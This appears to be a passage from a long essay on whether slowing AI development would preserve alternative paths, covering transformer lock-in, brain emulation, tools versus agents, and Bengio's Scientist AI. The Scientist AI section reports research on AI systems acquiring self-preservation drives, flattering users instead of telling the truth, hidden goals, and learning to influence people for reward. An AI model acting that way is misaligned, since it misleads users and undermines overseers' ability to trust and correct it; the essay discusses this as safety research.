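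Ten companies selling language models are something like ten manufacturers of light-water reactors. Their competition on price and quality benefits customers, but it provides little evidence about how a different design would have worked.

### People whom the leading method may not suit

The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* warns that some sectors and communities could end up without AI suited to them. Language models and similar systems need a lot of data, which advertisers have and schools mostly don't. Doctors may need to know why a system reached its conclusion, which these systems are poor at showing.

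Small languages are an obvious case. As *Convergence* explains, developers get better results from a huge amount of mediocre text than from a little excellent text, which favours English. Speakers of a language with few written records can't make up for the shortage by choosing their texts carefully. Yet projects to preserve Indigenous languages also train transformers on Nvidia's chips. The people running these projects may have found that transformers work best even with little text, or they may have had no other usable tools.

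There are firmer numbers for Colombian law, which is unlikely to have been a priority for American or Chinese developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so a general-purpose system can serve a specialised community fairly well. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, which is worse than the best model alone.

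A Colombian lawyer therefore gains little protection from asking several models. The study recommends better individual models and answers tied to legal sources, neither of which requires a new kind of AI. Specialised versions of existing models can also help. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) tracked how the later stages of training change which solutions to climate change a model mentions, and found that specialised models can preserve a broader range.

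The OECD essay concedes that concentrating on one method might be efficient, because researchers waste less effort on dead ends. Nobody has measured how valuable the lost variety of methods would have been.

### Money and ideas outside the mainstream

Investors have also funded alternatives to language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a critic of language models, left Meta in 2025 to found a company that builds world models, which learn to predict how actions change an environment. His company and World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded to work on models of three-dimensional space, each raised about a billion dollars in early 2026.

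Researchers are also interested in alternatives. In Khanbayov and Kurban's counts, papers on world models rose from 4 in 2023 to 40 in 2025, and papers on state-space models rose from 3 to 42. A state-space model carries forward a compact summary as it reads, so doubling the length of a text doubles the work, while in a standard transformer it quadruples the comparisons. But early growth is a poor guide to later success. Khanbayov and Kurban tested a set of early signs, including fast recent growth, on data up to 2022. Of the 71 topics with those signs, only 19 later tripled in size.

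A billion dollars would pay for a dozen new chips even at the highest price Hooker gives, so these companies can run serious trials. That is still very little compared with spending on the leading method. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate that companies could spend more than $5 trillion on AI data centres by 2030, over 5,000 times as much. World models are also similar to language models. They are neural networks that run on the same chips, and many use transformers. Investors have given far less to ideas that would need different hardware.

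New ideas in AI can sometimes be combined with old ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with tree search, a much older technique that examines possible sequences of moves. Nvidia and the Israeli company AI21 Labs have released language models that mix transformer layers with state-space layers. Nuclear engineers could not test heavy water in a similar way, by adding a little to a light-water reactor. AI is therefore less vulnerable to lock-in than nuclear power was, at least for ideas that fit into an existing system, which a brain emulation would not.

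AI may also make unusual ideas easier to test. Hooker complained that efficient code for unfamiliar chips takes rare skills to write, and an AI system that writes such code would remove some of the disadvantage that held back capsule networks. But *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on handing research tasks to AI agents, warns that agents learn from existing papers and so will tend to recommend famous methods. A researcher who relies on them may never hear of a neglected one. The paper argues for this effect without measuring it, but the argument is plausible. If it is right, AI will help people test unusual ideas they already have much more than it helps people find such ideas.

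### Would the leading laboratories switch?

The leading laboratories could also change direction themselves. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that the laboratories are content to make their models larger while that works, and that if it stops working, they will all turn to research at once and find a new approach if there is one. Another reader thought they were already working hard on every available approach because they are in a race.

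They would have strong reasons to switch. A design that did the same work with half the computing power would save them a lot of money. They also seem quick to adopt other people's improvements. *Convergence* describes refinements that began in university laboratories, small companies or China and soon spread across the field.

But the laboratories might switch too late for Grace's purposes. As one of the Astral Codex Ten readers pointed out, models may keep improving as they get larger until they reach AGI. The laboratories would then get there without having to look for anything else, and the first kind of advanced AI would be the kind they already had.

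Rapid development can also remove the demand for an alternative. Today's models mostly stop learning when their developers release them. Some researchers want to build models that keep learning from experience, as people do. Another reader thought there was little point in doing this at full scale while companies were replacing their models every couple of months. At a slower pace, customers would have more use for a model that improved on the job.

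The laboratories will also judge which designs are better by their own standards. They would quickly adopt a design that was cheaper or scored higher on benchmarks. They have much less reason to adopt one that scored 5 per cent lower but was easier to understand, worked well for languages with few speakers, or helped people do their jobs instead of doing the jobs for them.

### What limits on training would do

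The safety campaigners' main proposal is to limit the largest training runs. This would free some chips, but most would probably go to other work on language models. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its computing power for its largest runs, 38 per cent for its other work on language models, and 2 per cent for alternatives. A new limit cuts the largest runs to 20 per cent, and the company divides the freed 40 per cent between the other two in their existing proportions. The alternatives then get 4 per cent, twice as much as before, but language models still get 96 per cent.

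The numbers are invented, and a real company might respond more boldly. If laboratories look for new approaches only when larger models stop bringing worthwhile gains, a legal limit would make them start looking sooner. This is the best reason to think that a pause would help the alternatives. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban publishing research into more efficient methods, and that ban would prevent much of this search.

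The effect of a limit on computing power for training would depend largely on where governments set it. Suppose the best existing models each took 100 units to train. With a limit of 50, and the old models still on sale, no newcomer using the same method could match them, so the leaders would be safe from competition. With a limit of 100, newcomers could catch up, and the leaders would lose the advantage of being able to train larger models. There would be more competition between companies, but not necessarily between methods. A new design often needs more computing power at first because nobody has learned how to run it efficiently. Training one that needed 200 units to match the leaders would be illegal under either limit, even if a few years of work could have reduced the requirement to 50.

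A halt in training would also leave companies free to sell their existing models. Closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, take about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, according to research that Brookings cites. Customers who build software around one of these models find it costly to switch. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, an older model, hundreds of applications needed expensive changes. During a long pause, more customers would come to depend on the same models, and the companies would have years of income to spend on whatever came next.

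The owners of computing power might do well too. Three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, which customers rent over the internet. AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argues that such companies benefit from scarce computing power because they control the supply, and from more efficient models because they can deliver more at lower cost. A limit on chip production would make computing power scarce, and outsiders with unproven ideas would be among the first unable to afford it. A limit on training runs alone might instead make it more available, because the largest buyers would need fewer chips.

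A slowdown meant to protect alternatives would have to exempt experiments with unfamiliar designs. Those exemptions would worry people concerned about safety, because an unfamiliar design may be dangerous in ways researchers haven't seen before.

Other measures don't require anybody to slow down. The OECD essay suggests public computing power, funders who can tolerate failure to back unfashionable methods, and benchmarks that reward qualities such as low energy use. It also acknowledges that governments often lack the expertise to choose well and have far less money than the companies. But even a modest programme could show whether any neglected method is promising enough to be worth waiting for, which nobody knows at present.

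A short pause would barely affect the generation of researchers that Benzon worried about. A doctorate takes about five years, whereas the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was six months and OpenAI's halts in 2026 lasted about two weeks. Universities can teach other approaches with or without a pause, as long as they still employ people who know them.

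## Brain emulation: an alternative that needs a long wait

Brain emulation, Grace's example of a different first path, is much further off than world models and state-space models, which companies are already testing. Nobody has yet made a faithful working copy of even a worm's brain.

A brain emulation has to do more than imitate a person's behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would reproduce the processes inside the brain that wrote the diary, so it would either have the memory or know that it didn't.

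### From a dead brain to a running copy

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a detailed roadmap. In outline, researchers have to preserve a brain, scan it, reconstruct its wiring, model how its cells behave, and run the result. So far they have got furthest with very small animals:

| | Neurons | Wiring map | Best computer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | complete since 1986 | crawls, but can't learn |
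| Fruit fly | about 167,000, including the nerve cord | complete | feeds and grooms |
| Mouse | 70 million | about a 500th of the brain | small regions only |
| Human | 86 billion | tiny fragments | all neurons, with guessed wiring |

Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals before scanning it because no current method can map every connection in a living brain. The scan then destroys the tissue, so if it misses a molecule that turns out to matter, researchers cannot scan that brain again.

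The usual way to scan brain tissue is to cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. A newer method swells the tissue with a polymer to about twenty times its normal size, so that cheaper light microscopes can pick out the connections. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay with rough estimates made partly by an AI model, puts the cost of scanning a human brain with electron microscopes at about $100 billion. Swelling the tissue might cut the cost to $4 billion, with 16,000 light microscopes working for a year, but engineers haven't yet combined the necessary speed and sharpness in one instrument.

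Software then traces each neuron through millions of images, and people correct its mistakes. In September 2026 an international team published the largest whole-brain map so far, of a male fruit fly. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with help from AI. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour.

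Mammals' neurons are also larger and more tangled. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that checking one fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost up to $300 million and checking it at least $7 billion.

AI is reducing this work quickly. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80, but 40 hours for each of 70 million neurons, divided by 80, still comes to about 17,500 years of full-time work. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit laboratory, is trying to make tracing easier by labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins, and expects its method to cut the cost of mapping at least a hundredfold. Schons thinks that with such tools a mouse map might take five years and $100 million. Januszewski and Jain,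 who develop Google's mapping software, are more cautious in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). Their next projects include part of a mouse brain, and they describe modelling a human brain as out of reach.

A wiring map is also only part of what a model needs. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that it gives the number of connections between two cells but not how strong they are or how long a signal takes to cross. The best-known fly model, from 2024, works without this information by giving every neuron the same settings and multiplying every connection count by one constant, which its makers found by trial and error. Surprisingly, this was enough for simulated sugar to trigger the activity that makes a fly feed.

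In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body, which walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. But the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists large gaps. Staff set by hand how strongly the brain's signals move the body, and they used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry such signals in a real fly. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, controls the walking. Learning is mostly missing. After the September map came out, hobbyists posted videos of simulated fly brains playing computer games, and Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies".

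To find the right settings, researchers need recordings from living brains. The best recordings of a worm capture about half of its 300 neurons for a few minutes. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes the best-studied piece of mouse brain, a cubic millimetre. Its map has 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, with recordings from 76,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings to cover large brains poorly for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to work out what cells do from what they look like, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

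Learning is even harder to capture, because connections between neurons change over hours and days, and a scanning method that destroys the brain can record them only once. A model with slightly wrong rules for these changes might behave normally for a minute but then become less and less like the original brain.

Running the model is the smallest obstacle to brain emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120th of real-time speed, but they had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan.

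In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that extending existing technology might be enough for emulation, and saw no such clear route to AI. AI has since attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. This is some evidence for Grace's view that the first path people take isn't always the one that looked most promising beforehand, though it doesn't show that emulation was the better path.

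### Would a world that began with emulations be better?

The main attraction is that an emulation would have human motives. Developers of other AI systems have to specify the goals they want or train them in, and may fail. Copying a brain would copy its motives too, even if nobody understood how they worked.

The first emulations would also be few and slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each would need about 20,000 top AI chips, cost $40,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. All the AI chips it expects to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations. Governments and courts might find it easier to adapt to 5,000 expensive digital people than to millions of cheap AI agents.

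But copying might not preserve the motives. Drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change how people think, and a model with errors of that size could produce a person who is, in the essay's words, "effectively drunk or insane". Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, in which case it isn't clear whose motives they would have. Even a perfect copy of a ruthless person would be ruthless. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation would make AI safer, and is now less sure.

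The copies could be victims too. An owner could make a thousand copies of a good worker, restart them all every morning from the same rested state, and delete them at night. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects competition between copies to push their wages down to about the cost of running them. If an emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run, nobody would use one to replace a professional who earns $200 an hour. If the cost fell to $20, employers could keep adding copies until pay in that profession approached $20, for humans as well. Emulations have a stronger claim to consciousness than language models, because they would reproduce the processes that go on in conscious brains. A future with billions of exploited emulations might be much worse than one that ran on unfeeling software, even if no human died.

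Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that researchers pursuing emulation might learn how parts of the brain work before they could copy a whole one, and use what they learned to build a new kind of AI. Such a system would be partly brain-like but without human motives, and its makers might understand it less well than they would an emulation or an ordinary AI system.

At present this looks like a small danger. The essay estimates that another $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. But that estimate depends on ordinary AI advancing quickly anyway. If governments stopped work on language models for decades and let brain research continue, brain-inspired AI could easily arrive before emulation. A pause meant to let emulation come first would therefore increase the danger Bostrom warned about.

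### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom's more general objection in the same book was that somebody, perhaps an emulation, would eventually build AI that surpassed emulations. Humanity would then have gone through two dangerous transitions, when going straight to AI might have meant only one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. If the later move to AI still carries a 20 per cent risk, the total risk of developing emulations first is 28 per cent. That route is safer only if it brings the risk of the later move below about 11 per cent.

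Bostrom accepted that emulations could work on controlling AI, and that people who thought faster would be better able to keep up with it. How much they would help depends on their number. A few thousand emulations running at near-human speed would usefully add to the world's safety researchers, but they probably wouldn't halve the danger from AI by themselves. Much of the benefit might come from the extra years of waiting, which biological researchers could also use.

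Grace argues on the assumption that there is no risk of catastrophe. That assumption greatly weakens Bostrom's objection, but it also weakens the best argument for emulation just as much, since human motives are valuable mainly as protection against a machine with bad ones. The remaining argument is that emulations would care about friendship, music and their children, and would have some influence over what kind of AI came next. This could matter a great deal if early minds shape later ones, but it is much more speculative than the safety benefit.

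### How many years?

Schons's optimistic forecast is a first human emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, provided that researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons. Schons adds that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Taking "the late 2040s" as 2048, AGI would have to wait this many years for emulation to catch up:

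| AGI would otherwise arrive in | Emulation in 2048 | Emulation in 2068 | Emulation in 2098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 17 | 37 | 67 |
| 2036 | 12 | 32 | 62 |
| 2046 | 2 | 22 | 52 |

All of these dates are guesses, so the range is very wide. The two-year wait requires slow progress in AI and fast progress in neuroscience. If AGI is five to ten years away, the wait is at least 12 years, more than twice the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes. At today's death rate, about a billion people would die during a 17-year wait. More money would shorten the wait, but nobody knows by how much, because some of the obstacles are gaps in knowledge.

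A pause that long would also probably collapse. If it had the same chance of failing every year and lasted ten years on average, it would have about an 18 per cent chance of lasting 17 years and less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting 37. Suppose emulation would make the future 30 points better, as path B did in the invented example, and has an even chance of working. With an 18 per cent chance that the pause lasts, the expected gain is 2.7 points, before subtracting whatever people lose by going 17 years without advanced AI.

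### When faster AI brings the alternative closer

These forecasts assume that people do most of the work. According to the essay, human emulation could follow in about a year if AGI arrived tomorrow. AGI could do nearly all the checking and might work out how neurons learn by simulating their molecules. Some steps would still take time. For example, cultured neurons need one to three months to mature, and any sensible team would emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain. The essay describes six months as very optimistic and more than a year as quite likely.

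Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole process this much, because it involves dozens of sequential steps, many of which depend on chemistry and living tissue. I find this more convincing than the one-year figure, since nobody has shown that simulation can reveal how neurons learn. But on either view, better AI would make emulation come sooner.

So AI development can open up an alternative as well as close it off, and a slowdown could delay the alternative it was meant to protect. The size of the delay would depend on what governments restrict. A limit on the largest training runs would probably not affect PATHFINDER, which is a specialised tool. A limit on chips could be a bigger problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want international supervision of anyone with more than eight top chips, and a single human emulation might need 20,000.

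If the essay is roughly right, the best time to pause for emulation would be just after AI became good enough to help with it and before anyone built superintelligence. A pause that lasts ten years on average has a 90 per cent chance of lasting through its first year. Pausing at that point would still need worldwide agreement, just when breaking the agreement would be most tempting, and the AI helping with emulation would have to be safe to use. The essay estimates a chance of about 1 per cent that emulations are useful and that the world agrees to such a pause.

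AGI also wouldn't necessarily stop people from emulating brains later. If people stayed in charge, they could probably do it sooner than if they had delayed AGI, though they would lose the chance to have emulations first. For Grace's argument, that loss matters only if the first kind of AI has a lasting influence that later kinds can't undo, and the strongest reason to want human-like minds to have that influence is safety.

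An alternative this distant is therefore a poor reason to slow AI for decades, however good it might turn out to be, but a better reason to pay for early tests. Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a very small brain, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years for about $100 million. If they failed, there would be no reason to wait for the human version. If they succeeded, the forecasts for larger brains would have their first evidence.

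## Assistive tools or autonomous agents: can the direction be chosen?

Many people already use AI that helps them think and work. An assistive tool leaves a person in charge of a task, while an autonomous agent carries out the whole task itself. The same language model can power either, so the difference lies mostly in what companies train the model to do and what they build around it. If people can influence the direction of AI development at all, they should be able to influence the choice between tools and agents.

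In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the choice between tools and agents is an illusion. If they are right, the lost-opportunity argument fails, because a slowdown would only postpone the same result. Matthew Barnett argued against pausing AI before co-founding Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Their business interest in the conclusion is a good reason to check each step of the argument, but it doesn't make any step wrong.

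### The argument from history

Barnett and colleagues think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, where people can put barriers in the water's way but it still reaches the bottom.

Their first evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at the same time, soon after it becomes possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in a molten mineral and passing a current through it. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained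 GPT-4 two years later.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a monarch. The authors infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

### What simultaneous invention leaves open

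The aluminium example is a good one because Hall and Héroult found the same process as well as the same product. But they had also learned the same nineteenth-century chemistry, so their discovery is evidence that people with the same knowledge tend to take the same next step. That is weaker than the claim that every society ends up with the same technology. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out what people could have invented but didn't.

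Even when an invention is inevitable, its design and ownership may not be. Several countries built nuclear power stations in the 1950s and 1960s but chose different reactors. Private companies ran most American telephones, while the Post Office took over nearly all of Britain's network in 1912. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but the technique changed Europe much more, partly because an alphabet needs far fewer pieces of type than Chinese writing does.

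The comparison with the Aztecs is weaker than it looks. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use carts. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but carried goods along them without wheels. A lack of draught animals can't fully explain this, because people can push a handcart. Drago concludes that either societies have some choice about what to develop, or they don't always find the best solution. Either conclusion undermines the claim that efficiency alone determines what societies develop.

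Barnett and colleagues could reply that Mexico has wheels today. Drago thinks this reply makes the theory impossible to disprove, since any missing technology might still arrive later. But Mexico got wheels when the Spanish conquered the Aztecs and brought their own technology, so the example also supports the view that competition eventually removes differences between societies. It can't support the claim about order and timing, because the difference had lasted for many centuries before the conquest.

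Mechanize's own plans also don't fit easily with the idea that technologies arrive in a fixed order. Barnett and colleagues accept that a company can make full automation arrive sooner. If it does so without speeding up assistive tools by the same amount, it changes which of them matures first. If some people can speed up a technology, others can presumably delay it.

Another critic argues that nothing is inevitable because history depends so much on single decisions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. The example shows that one person can change the course of history, but it doesn't show that people can deliberately choose that course.

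### Bans, cloning and nuclear power

Barnett and colleagues list restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers, but Protestantism still spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years.

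They acknowledge two cases that seem to go the other way. One is nuclear power, which regulation nearly ended in the United States. They reply that giving it up was easy because coal, oil and gas could do the same job for about the same price. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them. But only nine countries have them now, although others could make them, and the world's stockpile is far smaller than during the Cold War.

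The other case is human cloning, which they call an apparently genuine counterexample. They argue that clones would give a country no competitive benefit for decades or longer, and that the technology has been feasible for only about one generation. So they think the ban is weak evidence about technologies that bring large and immediate advantages.

This narrows their claim considerably, from all technology to technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that the narrower claim can't be tested either, because anything people decline to build then counts as not advantageous enough. That objection is too strong, since people can estimate an advantage beforehand, and most would expect advanced AI to have a large one. More importantly, a generation is long compared with the proposed pauses. The longest pause with a definite length in the main proposals is about five years,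 and restraint over cloning has already lasted several times that.

Barnett and colleagues deny only that people can give up a technology for good. They concede that people may be able to delay or regulate it, which is all a slowdown requires. As one critic put it, a car that is bound to stop can do so by braking gently or by hitting a wall. Even if people can't prevent automation, they can reasonably care about its timing if when and how it arrives affects what kind it is, who owns it and what safeguards it has. Another critic accepts that automation is inevitable but thinks that who benefits from it is still an open question.

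### Would full automation win anyway?

The last step of the argument is economic and doesn't depend on the history. Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to clean rooms. A vacuum cleaner needs a person to push it, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of people cleaning. But a factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with no human cleaners. They think the same reasoning applies to nearly every job.

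Autonomous agents have a real advantage over assistive tools, and it grows as AI gets better. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work almost instantly. If people have to do the rest at their usual speed, the project still takes ten days, however good the AI becomes. The only way to remove that limit is to have AI replace those people. If the project is a search for a cancer treatment, keeping them means that some patients get the treatment too late.

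But a company can automate most of a job and still keep somebody in charge. If one person earning $20 an hour supervises 50 cleaning robots, supervision costs 40 cents per robot-hour. A company would save very little by dropping the supervisor, and a law requiring one would be cheap to obey. If each robot replaces one cleaner, though, 49 of the 50 jobs are gone. So it may be much easier to keep people in control of AI than to keep them employed. The supervisor also has to understand what the robots are doing, which is easier with cleaning than with research.

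The technology that wins in the market may not be best for everyone. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, their next-best job would pay $15, and a machine can do the work for $19. Automating saves the company $1 an hour but costs the worker $5, so together they are $4 worse off. If the machine can do the work for $5, the company saves $15 and could easily compensate the worker. Automation that is only slightly cheaper than a worker can therefore do more harm than good, but much cheaper automation can make everyone richer if the owners share the gains.

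In an earlier essay that Drago quotes, Barnett estimated a one in three chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. Barnett and colleagues expect investments, welfare and charity to support people instead, and they point out that rich countries already redistribute a lot of money. Drago replies that many governments with large oil revenues neglect their citizens because they don't need their citizens' work. The most successful redistribution has been in countries where governments depend on taxpayers, so it is weak evidence about what would happen in a country where hardly anybody earns a wage.

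This gives Drago a reason to act early. People can pay for assistive tools while they have incomes. If agents replace enough of them first, the market for those tools might shrink until nobody can afford to develop them. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, had made a similar argument in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. He argued that workers whom machines replace, unlike those they assist, lose their bargaining power and with it the power to change course. Haste could plausibly close off an alternative in this way. But people without jobs can still vote, and nobody knows how many would have to lose their jobs before it happened.

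### AI that makes people better at their work

Four years before the Mechanize essay, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) described a different direction in *How AI Fails Us*. They object that mainstream AI development aims to outdo people, treats independence from people as a measure of success, and gives a small group of engineers control over a great deal of money. They want technology that supplies what people lack, gives them a say in its goals, and develops in many places at once.

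Their economic evidence comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who separated two effects of technology on American workers. Automating existing tasks reduces workers' share of income, while creating new tasks for people increases it. From 1947 to 1987 the two effects roughly balanced. Over the next thirty years, automation sped up, new tasks appeared more slowly, and workers' share fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in wage inequality to automation.

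Most of this happened before modern AI. Other things also changed, including the power of large companies and the strength of regulation. The figures are much better evidence that automation can harm workers than that companies had an equally profitable alternative.

Siddarth and colleagues draw on the history of computing. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart started a project to extend people's intellect instead of imitating it. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows. Researchers at Xerox built on these ideas, and Apple's Macintosh brought many of them to a wide public in 1984. An American military research agency also paid for the network that became the internet, under a programme begun by J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted people and computers to work as partners.

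Nobody had to slow AI research for any of this to happen. But the AI of the 1960s could do very little that customers would pay for, so Engelbart wasn't competing with a product that could replace the user. A tool that helps accountants is harder to sell when another company sells AI that can do the accountants' work.

Siddarth and colleagues also mention Taiwan, where more than half of the country's 24 million people have used two online platforms for public consultation. That participation is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the resulting decisions were better. They admit that nobody has measured the total value of projects like these, partly because the usual AI benchmarks don't capture it.

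There is better evidence that assistive AI makes individual workers more productive. *Not All Is Well with AI* (Acemoglu, 2026) cites a trial in which programmers worked 56 per cent faster with Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and a study in which ChatGPT helped weaker writers improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-service staff did better when AI gave them information to use with customers. Acemoglu adds that the overall results are mixed.

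These studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. To show that assistance is the better path, researchers would also have to compare it with an agent doing the whole job, and that comparison changes as agents improve. Drago wrote in 2025 that assistive tools were more useful than agents, which were much less reliable then than they are now. Siddarth and colleagues had cited Copilot as a partial alternative to autonomous AI, but companies have since used similar models to build agents that write whole programs. Barnett and colleagues predicted this pattern, in which AI assists people only until it can replace them.

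### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that ordinary training can give AI systems goals that nobody intended. A model that learns by imitating people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. If developers then reward it for answers that people like, it may learn to please people instead of telling them the truth. Bengio therefore wants to build Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world but have no goals of its own.

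Scientist AI's developers would first change the training data. Many people have written that the Earth is flat, and an ordinary language model learns to continue such text convincingly. Scientist AI would instead learn from a record that a particular person made this claim on a particular date, and would have to explain why. A mistaken belief explains the claim far better than a flat Earth does. Only information such as direct measurements and mathematical proofs would enter the data as established fact. The system could then estimate how likely a statement is to be true, instead of predicting what somebody would say about it.

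Developers would also never reward the system for the effects of its answers. A forecasting system that was rewarded whenever a bank run it predicted took place might learn that alarming forecasts tend to come true because people read them and withdraw their money. Scientist AI would train only on a fixed set of data, so it would have no such opportunity to learn that influencing people brings rewards.

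A separate program would handle any actions, such as searching the web, and a guardrail would check each one. The guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the system's answer. Suppose the chance of harm is 5 per cent with the answer and 1 per cent without it. Answering then multiplies the odds of harm by about 5.2, so the system would withhold the answer if the developers had set the limit at 3. The same check could block dangerous actions by other companies' agents. Bengio and colleagues also want scientists to use the system for research, including on how to build more advanced AI safely.

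In July 2026 Bengio's non-profit organisation, LawZero, released a mathematical argument for the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. They argue that to cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. If that took 20 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, all 20 would occur together once in 10^20 cases. Real errors can have a common cause, which would make them much more likely to occur together. The proof therefore depends on the assumption that nothing in training pushes the errors towards the same harmful result.

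Scientist AI also depends on things that engineers have yet to build. Bengio and colleagues state what the software that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method. Their proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger systems that use the predictor to act. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. For now, Scientist AI is a detailed design with a proof about part of it, and nobody has shown it can match the leading models.

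The proposal has also moved closer to the systems it was meant to replace. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the world was demanding agents and that he was extending the design so the honest predictor could become one. It would estimate the chance that an action achieves the user's goal safely, then choose actions on that basis. This supports Barnett and colleagues' view that customers will insist on agents, but not their view that everyone will build roughly the same ones. An agent that chooses actions using an honest predictor's estimates would be quite different from one trained to maximize rewards.

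Money may matter more than demand. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-sized model would cost billions. Each of the two best-known world-model companies raised nearly thirty times as much in early 2026. Bengio thinks the leading laboratories could afford to try the Scientist AI design, which can use existing kinds of neural network and much the same training data. But he thinks competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company which diverted a fifth of its staff to the idea would fall behind if the idea failed, though a company already losing might take the risk. Critics fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late.

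### Who should decide

Some researchers who want a change of direction have rejected the idea of a pause. Within days of the 2023 letter, four researchers who had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models published a reply through the DAIR Institute, which one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) denied that AI development was a "preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run" and described it as a series of decisions that companies make for profit.

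Two years later, Barnett and colleagues claimed that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation, which is almost exactly what this statement denies. Both groups think speed is the wrong thing to debate, but for opposite reasons.

Gebru and colleagues want laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also want the people most affected to have a say, including artists whose work companies have used and workers who filter disturbing material. A six-month pause would not help these people if the same companies made the same decisions afterwards.

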